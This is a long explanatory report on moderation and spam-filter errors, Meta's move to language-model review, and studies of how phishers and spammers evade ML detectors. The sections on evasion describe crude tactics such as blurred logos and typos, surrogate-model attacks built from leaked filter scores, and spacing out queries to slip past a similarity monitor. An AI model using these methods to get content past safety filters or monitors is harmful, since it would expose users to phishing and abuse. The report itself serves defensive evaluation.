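False positives affect some users much more than others. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation APIs with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. It used four collections of English comments, two with mostly explicit hate and two with mostly implicit hate, which avoids slurs and open threats. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmless comments the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful comments it missed.

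| Service | Civil Comments (long, explicit) | HateXplain (short, explicit) | SBIC (real posts, implicit) | ToxiGen (machine-written, implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
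| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

(OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful comments, not 33.2%.)

Every service produced substantial numbers of both false positives and false negatives. Perspective's result on Civil Comments was one of the best in the table, but at that level of accuracy, if 0.1% of messages were harmful, only 2.3% of the messages it flagged would be harmful. The real figure should be higher, because ordinary traffic probably contains more obviously harmless messages than Civil Comments does.

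A different threshold would help in some of these cases. The study reports each service's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hateful comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 82.9%, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the comments it missed. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52.2%, barely better than guessing, so no threshold could reliably separate hateful comments from harmless ones.

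To look for causes, the researchers then took sentences that named a minority group, replaced the name with that of a majority group, and compared the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the versions that named a majority group. Sentences that named some other groups, such as Latinos, often scored slightly lower. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 comments about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

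The training data is a likely cause. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral group names were labelled as hate speech. A model trained on data like this learns to treat the name itself as evidence of hate. A lower threshold will block more posts in which members of a group describe their lives, answer abuse or reclaim a slur, much as Twitch's stricter settings blocked supportive sentences.

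Two researchers also read samples of the errors. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" helped some hateful comments pass, the same effect spammers get by adding good words, though here it was unintentional. Altered spelling explained at most 3% of the misses, but the datasets were not built to test deliberate misspelling. The researchers disagreed with some of the datasets' labels, judging that 2% to 13% of the apparent false positives were in fact hateful. All five services may have changed since 2024.

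Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers much more help choosing a threshold. Of the five services, only Perspective offered detailed guidance, and it shuts down at the end of this month.

### Updates that blocked ordinary mail and accounts

On 5 February 2026, a new Microsoft rule for checking links began to quarantine legitimate business email, and the incident lasted until 12 February. Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), says the rule was meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*, Microsoft said it keeps changing its criteria because senders have become better at avoiding detection.

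*Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a digest of news about the company's preliminary review, reports that a logic error made the system treat thousands of legitimate links as phishing. The system also blocked links in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, and sent administrators false warnings about malicious clicks. Other bugs in the security software then delayed the rollback. Microsoft didn't say how many users were affected.

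This was a programming mistake, unlike the false positives that any threshold regularly produces. But operators that have to respond quickly to evasion change their rules often, and each change can introduce another such mistake. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* lists several earlier incidents, including one in May 2025 when a machine-learning model marked messages from Gmail as spam.

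Microsoft could release the mail it had quarantined in February, but the effects of a faulty update to its spam rules in November were harder to reverse. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* reports that the servers for Outlook.com and Hotmail addresses rejected some legitimate messages and returned them to their senders, so recipients could not find them in their spam folders. Microsoft withdrew the update, but the senders had to notice the failure and send their messages again.

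Testing before release can't easily rule out such errors. If a new rule flags none of *n* randomly chosen innocent messages, an engineer can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate below one in 250,000 therefore takes about 750,000 innocent messages with no errors. Even then, the rule could block all the mail from one small company, because the sample might contain none of it.

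Customers who lose legitimate mail can create exceptions for particular senders, which can weaken the filter. Microsoft found that customers' exceptions applied to 63% of spoofed business-service emails in September 2026 (Touil, 2026, *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks*). It is unclear how many customers had added them because of false positives, but a stricter filter would give more customers a reason to add exceptions.

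Checks on an account's behaviour are hard to evade by changing words, but they also produce false positives. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that the company first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles and posts in intense bursts. Meta apologised, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). Bursts of activity are a reasonable sign of automated abuse, but a popular campaign also produces them on its busiest day.

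Other wrongful blocks came from bugs and had less to do with how the account behaved. Discord, a chat service, may have mistakenly banned about 8,200 accounts because of a bug (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*). Meta says that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

Important accounts sometimes get better protection. In October the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting his posts during the election. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. It told Brazil's electoral court that its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. A company would need a huge staff to promise the same to everyone.

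### Computing, delay and differing rules

A service that receives one billion messages a day must check an average of about 11,600 a second. If each check occupies a processor for 50 milliseconds, the service needs about 580 processors to keep up. A more thorough check that takes two seconds would require more than 23,000, and the service also needs extra capacity for busy periods.

When Hartmann and colleagues ran their tests, Amazon's list price was $0.0001 per 100 characters and Google's was $0.0005. At those prices, checking a billion 100-character messages a day would have cost $100,000 a day with Amazon and $500,000 with Google. The services' standard limits ranged from one to 25 queries a second, far too few for this much traffic. A platform of that size would negotiate a better price or run its own models, but a small forum may have to accept the standard terms.

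Gmail's spam checks ran short of capacity for nearly five hours on 24 January 2026. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a brief fault in one component caused other systems to repeat their requests, which overloaded the checks. Some mail arrived up to ten minutes late. Gmail also delivered messages that it had not fully checked, with a banner warning that it hadn't scanned them for spam or harmful software. During those hours, undisguised spam might have reached the inbox.

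To recover, engineers added computing capacity, limited the repeated requests and temporarily turned off some functions, including one kind of message analysis. The incident shows what a new check can put at risk, although a stricter filter didn't cause it. If the check is slow or fails, the service has to delay mail or deliver it with less protection. Other functions may depend on the same systems. In this incident, Gmail's labels for promotional and social mail also stopped working properly.

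A wrong verdict on one service can also cost a user access to others. In November Google suspended a software developer's account and later called this "a mistake on our part", caused by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts. Sharma (2026) points out in *A Google account ban just went viral* that such a suspension can lock someone out of Gmail, Photos, Drive and every other service they sign in to with Google. An operator can accept more errors from a detector that adds a warning label than from one that can lock a user out of all these services.

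A filter setting that works for one group of users may be wrong for another. A threshold that works in English can produce many more errors in a language with little training data, as Roblox's uneven protection in Arabic suggests. Laws also differ between countries. Meta restricted more than 27 million items in the second half of 2025 because of local laws, down from more than 35 million in the first half. These items did not break Meta's own rules, so a single worldwide decision on them would have been wrong somewhere. Companies that use the same moderation API also have different rules. A dating service may allow sexual language that a children's game has to block.

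### Meta's move from reviewers to language models

Language models could remove one of the main limits on how strict a filter can be. If a model can review flagged content cheaply, a service can afford to flag far more and check it all. Meta is now testing this on a very large scale.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published in March, said new models would take the lead only after they had consistently outperformed the company's existing systems in tests. By June, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Wallace, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, overstates that target, which covers requests in certain categories and not the whole workforce.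 The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the change should save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the models do better work.

The company's main evidence is that, on average, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In March it also reported early results in particular areas. A model that looked for adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. The company says the new models cover the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

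In the *Guardian*'s report of 25 November, employees complained of wrongly removed posts. According to Harrison Dupré's account of the report, some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to get a difficult case corrected.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in widely used languages and 100 in less common ones. If models reduce the 900 to 670 but increase the 100 to 200, the total falls by 13% to 870, while users of the less common languages face twice as many mistakes.

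Meta hasn't published the figures that would show whether something like this has happened. A 13% reduction in errors could mean that the share of wrong decisions fell from 10% to 8.7%, or from 2% to 1.74%. The company does not say how many cases it tested, how it chose them, or how the results varied by language and type of violation. It is also unclear which people the models were compared with. Meta said in March that it compares new systems with its most experienced reviewers before release, but its later claim refers only to "humans". The employees have direct experience of the failures, but they gave no error rates, and people inside a company mostly hear about cases that went wrong.

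Meta says that people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, but this too is disputed. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the case of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that Meta had closed her case and that she could not appeal again. She could reach only chatbots. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users can often appeal only to more AI. A person might have decided Ault's case quickly, but Meta did not explain what happened. If a similar model handles both the original decision and the appeal, it may well repeat its mistake.

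Meta says its new review models can follow slang, emoji meanings and changing code words, but it gives no success rate for posts disguised to fool them, which is the most important missing figure for evasion. It also doesn't say whether its comparison with human reviewers included such posts. The employees' complaints, as reported, aren't about deliberate evasion either.

Results on ordinary posts don't show whether human reviewers or Meta's model are harder to evade. A disguise that gets past one human reviewer may fail with the next, whereas one that gets past a model is likely to keep working on similar posts until Meta changes the model. People get tired and disagree with each other, so they could still miss more disguised posts overall. The rewriting tests by Jian and colleagues included neither Meta's system nor working human moderators. To find out, Meta would have to give both the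 same disguised posts, let the senders adapt to each, and publish how many got through.

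## Laboratory attacks and the attackers seen in practice

Operators deciding how much to spend on making a detector harder to evade need to know how senders evade detectors now. Laboratory attacks usually use the model's gradient. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack working systems rarely do. They guess, draw on their knowledge of the field and reuse old tricks. As a result, much of the research prepares defenders for attacks they rarely face.

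Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2018, describing the problems studied in most papers on defences as "abstract, toy games". They also pointed out that the human viewer's role varies between attacks. People watching the pirated boxing match want the sender to succeed, but a phisher, who imitates a real login page to steal passwords, has to fool both a detector and a person.

### Evidence from working systems

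Gilmer and colleagues argued mainly from examples. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* could add evidence from systems that outsiders rarely see, because four of its six authors worked in industry.

One account of Facebook's spam defences describes four layers. The first looks for automation, such as scripts and bots. The second checks whether the sender obtained access legitimately, which catches fake and hijacked accounts. The third looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kinds of classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked sender doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban, a removal, a puzzle to solve or no immediate response. The layers also share information, so a slightly suspicious account may get a lower posting limit.

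A laboratory attack that sends hundreds of quick queries would probably fail at the first layer, but the description gives no figures for how much each layer stops. The first three layers also do little to stop ordinary people from posting hate speech or nudity from genuine accounts. For these users, the content classifier is the main obstacle.

The team also looked for laboratory-style attacks among known incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Companies have little reason to publish such failures, so the team asked a security company for records from its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise imitations of well-known brands.

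In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent human analysts 9,174 that it was unsure about. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the classifiers. The others looked unlike the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

The phishers used simple tactics on the 100 pages, often several at once. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other elements on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Phishers had used tricks like these against text recognition for decades.

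This is good evidence that crude changes still confuse a production detector, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones, because the sample came from the queue for uncertain cases. A well-optimised page would be confidently scored as harmless and never enter that queue. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that the only way to be certain how someone made a page would be to ask them.

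Their remaining case was a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get each of ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages' code without changing how they looked. Testing each page once on each detector took 70 queries. Four teams got a perfect score, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting its queries, but a low count doesn't guarantee that the attack took little effort. The winning attack used the fewest queries, yet it came from two scientists at the security company Kaspersky who finished on day 42. The person in third place worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team's queries were automated and probably took little human effort. The finishing dates don't show how many hours anyone worked, because the winners had deliberately waited to see how others did.

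The winners explain on Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, that they considered training copies of the detectors and attacking those. They dropped the idea when they saw that the leader had a perfect score after only 343 queries, and relied on their expertise and luck instead. This only partly supports the argument about real attackers, because the contest rewarded low query counts. A criminal who could send queries freely might still have trained the copies.

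SpacePhish also reports that simple changes sometimes lowered the confidence of the contest's detectors by more than 50%. A lower score doesn't necessarily get a page past the detector, but it shows how much an attacker can achieve without calculating anything.

### What researchers assume and what practitioners fear

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. According to the slides for their talk, 88 of the 1,549 papers dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these 88 papers, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images. Only 5% studied malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% experimented on a real system.

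More than a quarter of the papers didn't mention cost. Three gave a figure in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own time. Basic terms also varied in meaning. Some researchers gave a "white-box" attacker the model's training data and others did not, so two papers with similar descriptions could test quite different attackers.

The team stresses that each paper may be correct on its own terms, and that the problem is what the field as a whole leaves out. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also questioned whether the standard laboratory measure applies to deployed models. Some later research, including the tests of Twitch, Gmail and commercial image services described earlier, has begun to cover what was left out.

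Surveys suggest that practitioners don't give these attacks a high priority either. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies, most of which didn't know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning. When Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the typical response was "Why do so?" That same year, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritise these attacks when many attacks that were more common already got past detectors.

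*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared their answers with the six most studied kinds of attack. All six could apply to systems in use, but studies of these attacks often assumed the attacker had information that would be hard to obtain in practice.

Surveys measure concern about attacks, which is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. A company that doesn't look for an attack is unlikely to report one, and many developers told Boenisch and colleagues in 2021 that they had never thought about securing their models. The surveys also cover users of AI in general, most of whom have less to fear from hostile users than a mail provider does.

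### Whether the altered page still deceives people

If a change that fools the detector also alerts the victim, the attack success rate overstates the danger. Two user studies tested whether phishing pages changed in this way alert users.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots of 18 real phishing pages and two legitimate pages. The phishing pages came from cases that a security company's detector had been unsure about. Participants, who didn't know the study was about phishing, rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five of them averaged about 4.5.

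These ratings probably exaggerate the danger. The researchers chose the 18 pages from hundreds, most of which they considered poorly made, and placed the most convincing ones first. The question was also ambiguous, because someone could agree that a copy of PayPal's login page shows a popular brand without being willing to type in a password.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* They told 470 people in the United States that the study was about phishing and asked them to judge 15 screenshots each. Half saw genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw genuine pages, phishing pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and real evasive pages from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected.

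| Pages | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 86–88% |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Altered in the laboratory, with typos | 85% |
| Altered in the laboratory, with extra images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Real evasive phishing | 63% |

Typos helped people recognise the page as fake, but the other three changes made no significant difference. Few participants noticed these changes. Only 4% of the 89 comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background. The size of a change poorly predicted its effect on people, since a new background alters far more of the picture than a misspelled word does.

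The real evasive pages were somewhat easier to recognise than ordinary phishing, which fits the evidence that phishers use crude methods. But the researchers compared different pages rather than the same pages before and after a change, so the evasive pages may have been worse imitations to begin with. Both papers also describe the 9,174 pages from July 2022 as evasions or false negatives, although the original study reports only that the detector's results for them were uncertain.

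A change can help an attacker even if it makes a phishing page less convincing. The detector built by Yuan and colleagues caught 98% of phishing pages in ordinary tests. If the remaining 2% deceive about half their viewers, an unaltered page has roughly a 1% chance of getting past the detector and deceiving someone. Pages with typos deceived 15% of participants, so adding typos helps the attacker if more than about 7% of the altered pages get past the detector. Participants were on the lookout for phishing, and a distracted person would presumably miss more.

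### Whether operators need robust models

If real attacks are mostly simple, operators may be able to manage them without models trained to resist laboratory attacks, as Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue for most companies in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and that the resulting model will usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In the 2020 survey, only six of the 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the task.

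They compare the expected cost of errors for an ordinary model and a robust one. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and an error on an attack costs *c*ₐ. The two models cost the same when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and the right side assumes that the robust model handles attacks as accurately as other inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to *z* = *pA*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate without attacks, and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

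The answer changes greatly if an attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. When an error on an attack costs *k* times as much, the largest acceptable loss is

$$z=\frac{p\,k\,A}{1-p+p\,k}$$

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Equal | 0.1 points |
| 0.1% | 20 times | 1.9 points |
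| 1% | Equal | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 20 times | 16 points |

Raff and colleagues accept that the costs of mistakes can be very unequal. A borrower who is approved by mistake may repay the loan, while a fraudster will have moved the money out of reach. They also expect more attacks on models that judge potentially hostile customers than on models a company uses internally. Spam filters and moderation systems clearly belong to the first group, so the advice for an average company doesn't settle the question for them.

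But existing robust models don't meet the equation's optimistic assumption. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier, and it classifies 75.28% of attacked images correctly. If 1% of inputs were attacks, the model would be worth using only if an error on an attack did at least about eight times as much harm as an ordinary error. Also, *p* should count only attacks that the robust model would stop. Training a model to resist faint pixel changes does nothing to stop a hijacked account and may do little about a missing logo, so a service can face constant evasion and still gain almost nothing from this kind of robustness.

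Other controls can stop some attacks even when the model itself is not robust. Black-box attacks, for example, often send many nearly identical queries. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10 images to test a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor but in only 13 with it, because the monitor detected the other 87 first.

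The attacker could hide by sending harmless queries between the suspicious ones. With 35 harmless rounds after each real one, the attack succeeded 23 times, and with longer gaps it nearly always succeeded. But the harmless rounds would lengthen an attack from about 15 rounds to more than 500. A group could also spread its queries over many accounts, which would force the service to compare queries from different users. Monitoring doesn't protect against an attacker who needs no queries, such as one with a copy of the model. This was the case in the Gmail study, where gradients did help.

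### Attacks that leave no record

Defenders of laboratory research can reply that nobody would notice a successful gradient-based attack. If an attacker works out the change on their own computer and sends one message that gets past the filter, the service logs it as an ordinary delivery.

Eykholt and colleagues describe a case in which such an attack would have been feasible. Researchers found that Proofpoint, an email security company, included its filter's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter, and used the copy to design messages that would evade the original. Criminals could have done the same, and their messages would not have shown how they were made.

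The possibility of such an attack isn't evidence that criminals have used it. Of the four incidents Eykholt and colleagues review, only one was a real crime. In 2018 two fraudsters fooled a Chinese facial recognition system with photographs and a deepfake app, using a modified phone that fed the false images directly into the system. They could try as often as they liked without penalty, so they didn't need gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It takes this point from earlier work, so it adds little to the evidence from 2022.

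Automation is the more serious challenge to the claim that real attacks are simple. Berlin said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern, not calculating the best change. Language models can now do much of that engineering. The rewriting program built by Jian and colleagues, for example, used no gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace the gradient with random trial and error, keeping whichever change works best.

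Attackers could therefore become far more capable without computing a gradient, but the evidence doesn't show how many have done so. The large spam campaigns of 2026 described earlier still relied on invisible characters and hidden paragraphs, which suggests that many senders don't yet need anything better. However, mail companies noticed those campaigns partly because the tricks were easy to recognise.

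The evidence favours Raff and colleagues on which defences to prioritise, because simple evasions demonstrably work and robustness to small changes wouldn't stop most of them. But the evidence doesn't support ignoring optimised attacks altogether, especially for a service that returns scores or has published its model.

### Measuring cost instead of size

The size of a change says little about how hard it is to make. Mirroring a picture alters nearly every pixel and takes one click. Making a new web domain look years old might change a single entry in a detector's input, but an honest registration would take years. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, therefore measure the cheapest set of changes that gets a phishing page past a detector:

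$$\text{MEC}(x)=\min\{\,C(x\to x') : f(x')=\text{legitimate}\,\}$$

The minimal evasion cost (MEC) of a page *x* is the lowest total cost, *C*, of the edits that turn it into a page *x*′ that gets past the detector, *f*. If an attacker could get a page past the detector either by changing its security certificate, at a cost of 2, or by building up real traffic, at a cost of 8, its MEC would be 2.

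The study used 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. One unit of effort stood for a change that takes up to a day, and four units for one that takes several weeks. Fully disguising a surface feature, such as where the page's links lead, took two units, while disguising the domain's age or traffic took eight.

The researchers trained four kinds of model, with accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%, and tested evasion on 300 phishing pages that all four had caught. The median evasion cost was 2 for every model, so the more accurate ones were no harder to evade on a typical page. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the edits, depending on the model. For one model, these were the page's links, its certificate and where its form sends data.

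An operator can use such a result to decide what to fix, but removing one weakness may not be enough. When the researchers kept only eight features, most of them hard to fake, accuracy fell to 87–90% and the median cost stayed at 2. The eight included the certificate, which an attacker can obtain free within a day. Some pages became impossible to disguise within the attacker's budget only when the researchers also ruled out fully faking a domain's age, traffic and similar features. These were 17–19% of pages for three of the models and none for the fourth.

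Allagan and colleagues present a proof that changing the type of model can't overcome this limit. It shows that if a fraction α of the caught pages can pass after one edit of the easiest kind, then at least that fraction can evade detection with no more effort than that edit takes. This is true, but it assumes that the model already has the weakness, and a different model that gave little weight to easily changed features might not. The stronger finding is that four common models, trained in the usual way on the same data, all had it.

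The costs are also the researchers' own estimates. When they doubled the cost of surface changes, the median doubled to 4, so the ranking of features is more informative than the median. The data dates from 2015 and lacks signals that modern detectors use. The scale assumes that attackers build their reputation honestly. An attacker who hijacks an established website, as the senders of the gift-card emails did, gets its age and traffic at once, so a realistic estimate has to include the cost of stealing or buying access.

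### A test that could guide a deployment decision

A useful test starts with a particular sender and goal, such as a phisher who wants passwords from a company's staff. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating what the attacker knows about each component of the system and what the attacker can see of its output. If real senders see only that a message disappeared, testers shouldn't let their attack use the detector's probability scores, unless they also want to measure how much harm a leak would do.

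Testers should run the altered items through the whole pipeline, including sender checks, query limits and account penalties. They should try simple changes before optimised ones and record the working hours, computing time, accounts and queries each success required. They should also send unaltered copies for comparison.

People then need to judge whether the items that passed still work. Suppose 40% of altered pages pass the current detector, but they all contain typos and so deceive only 15% of viewers. A proposed replacement catches pages with typos and lets only 20% of altered pages through, but these have a new background and deceive 50% of viewers. The replacement halves the attack success rate, yet the chance that an altered page passes and deceives a viewer rises from 6% to 10%. The replacement might still be the better choice if a page with a new background took a week to make and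 a page with typos took a minute.

The test also has to measure false positives on ordinary traffic, at the threshold the operator would use. It should continue after the defender responds, because a trick is more useful to an attacker the longer it works.

None of this finds attacks that already pass without raising suspicion. To find them, an operator has to inspect a random sample of what its detector allowed. Even if a sample of 3,000 pages contains no phishing, a service that allows 300,000 pages a month could still be letting through up to about 300 phishing pages a month. When reviewers do find one, they usually can't tell whether its maker guessed or calculated how to evade the detector, which is why Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could tell.

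## Repairs that have been measured

An operator whose detector keeps missing altered content can clean up text before classifying it, train the model on manipulated examples, add a second model that looks for tampering, switch to a language model, or give more weight to evidence outside the message. Researchers have measured gains from all of these repairs, but often against attackers who did not know about them.

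### Cleaning and re-encoding text

The simplest repair restores altered words to their normal form before the classifier processes them. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested it on five phishing classifiers attacked with DeepWordBug, a program that misspells the words with the most influence on the verdict. One classifier used logistic regression, which adds up word weights much as early spam filters did. The misspellings changed its verdict on 431 of the 443 messages it had classified correctly. With the repair, it classified 406 of those 431 (94%) correctly. The weakest of the five recovered only 47%, but it had misclassified more than half of the messages before any attack.

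DeepWordBug chose its misspellings to fool the classifier alone, without the cleaning step. A sender who can test messages on the whole system could look for misspellings that survive cleaning.

RETVec, which Google developed for its own spam filter, encodes words so that a misspelling has little effect, instead of correcting it (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, *RETVec*, 2023). It writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits and uses up to 16 characters per word, which gives 384 digits. The strings "muddlewit" and "muddelwit" differ in only four of those digits, whereas a whole-word tokeniser treats them as unrelated. An inserted letter is harder to handle because it shifts all the later ones, so a small neural network turns the digits into a vector of 256 numbers. Its developers trained it on words from 157 languages, most of them with artificial typos, so that different versions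 of the same word would get similar vectors.

The test compared versions of a small language model that were trained to sort news items by topic and differed only in how they encoded words. Three programs then altered characters to make each version fail.

| Encoding | Accuracy on unaltered text | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords (SentencePiece) | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
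| Whole words | 89.4% | 32.3% | 63.9% |
| Vectors built from character sequences (fastText) | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec, binary digits only | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec, complete | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

Almost all of the protection came from the binary encoding. The trained network helped more with random typos than with deliberate attacks. With both in place, the attacks still succeeded almost half the time.

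Bursztein and colleagues also tried RETVec in a model from Google's spam filter, changing nothing except the encoding. They used an internal collection of test messages and held the false positive rate at 0.80%. Recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points, and the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed. If *m* is the old model's miss rate, then

$$0.38\,m\approx 0.51\%,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\approx 1.34\%$$

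The old model already caught about 98.7% of spam, and RETVec raised this to about 99.2%. The number of missed messages fell from roughly 13,400 to 8,300 per million spam messages.

Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) describes the 38% as an improvement in the "spam detection rate". That can't be literally true, because a recall of 98.7% cannot rise by 38%. The announcement also reports 19.4% fewer false positives and an 83% reduction in the model's use of Google's AI chips. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that false negatives fell by nearly 18%, less than half the reduction in the paper. Google may have set the threshold differently in production, trading some of the extra recall for fewer false positives, but the published figures don't confirm this.

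A false positive rate of 0.80% would be far too high for a whole mail service, since it is 2,000 times Microsoft's target. The tested model is only one part of Gmail's filter, so its gain doesn't show how much more spam Gmail stopped overall. The paper doesn't report how many of the test messages contained altered words, so some of the improvement may have come from better handling of ordinary text, especially in languages other than English.

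Google no longer maintains the public version of RETVec. A notice on the project's page, copied by ecosyste.ms' *RETVec*, announced this in April 2025, and the code became read-only that October, according to Google Research's *RETVec*. Neither page shows whether Gmail still uses it. RETVec offers no special protection when senders avoid misspellings and instead pad a message with harmless text, use coded vocabulary or have a language model rewrite the message in fluent prose.

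### Training on manipulated examples

Adversarial training has had mixed results on the detectors described so far. It helped a multimodal model flag disguised text, but it did little for word-based hate-speech detectors when senders deleted the spaces between words. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) reported that most deployed image classifiers did not use adversarial training, partly because it was harder to implement.

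Most tests of adversarial training also assume that the attacker has a model very similar to the target. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) identified three likely differences between an attacker's substitute and the real model: the source of the training data, the balance between classes in that data, and the model's architecture. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether adversarial training still helps when these differ.

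The experiment used three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. Each task had 24 model setups, which combined images from two search engines with three architectures and four class balances. Each setup was trained in ten ways, once on ordinary images and nine times with manipulated images making up a fifth of the training data. Seven of the attacks were optimised on a substitute model, and six were simple changes such as blurring a picture or inverting its colours. The experiment took about 130,000 evaluations.

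Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images much less than it did in the standard laboratory tests. Eight of the nine kinds changed the average score by less than 0.2%, and the ninth lowered it by 4.26%. The loss may have been smaller because the tasks were easy and the share of manipulated images was modest.

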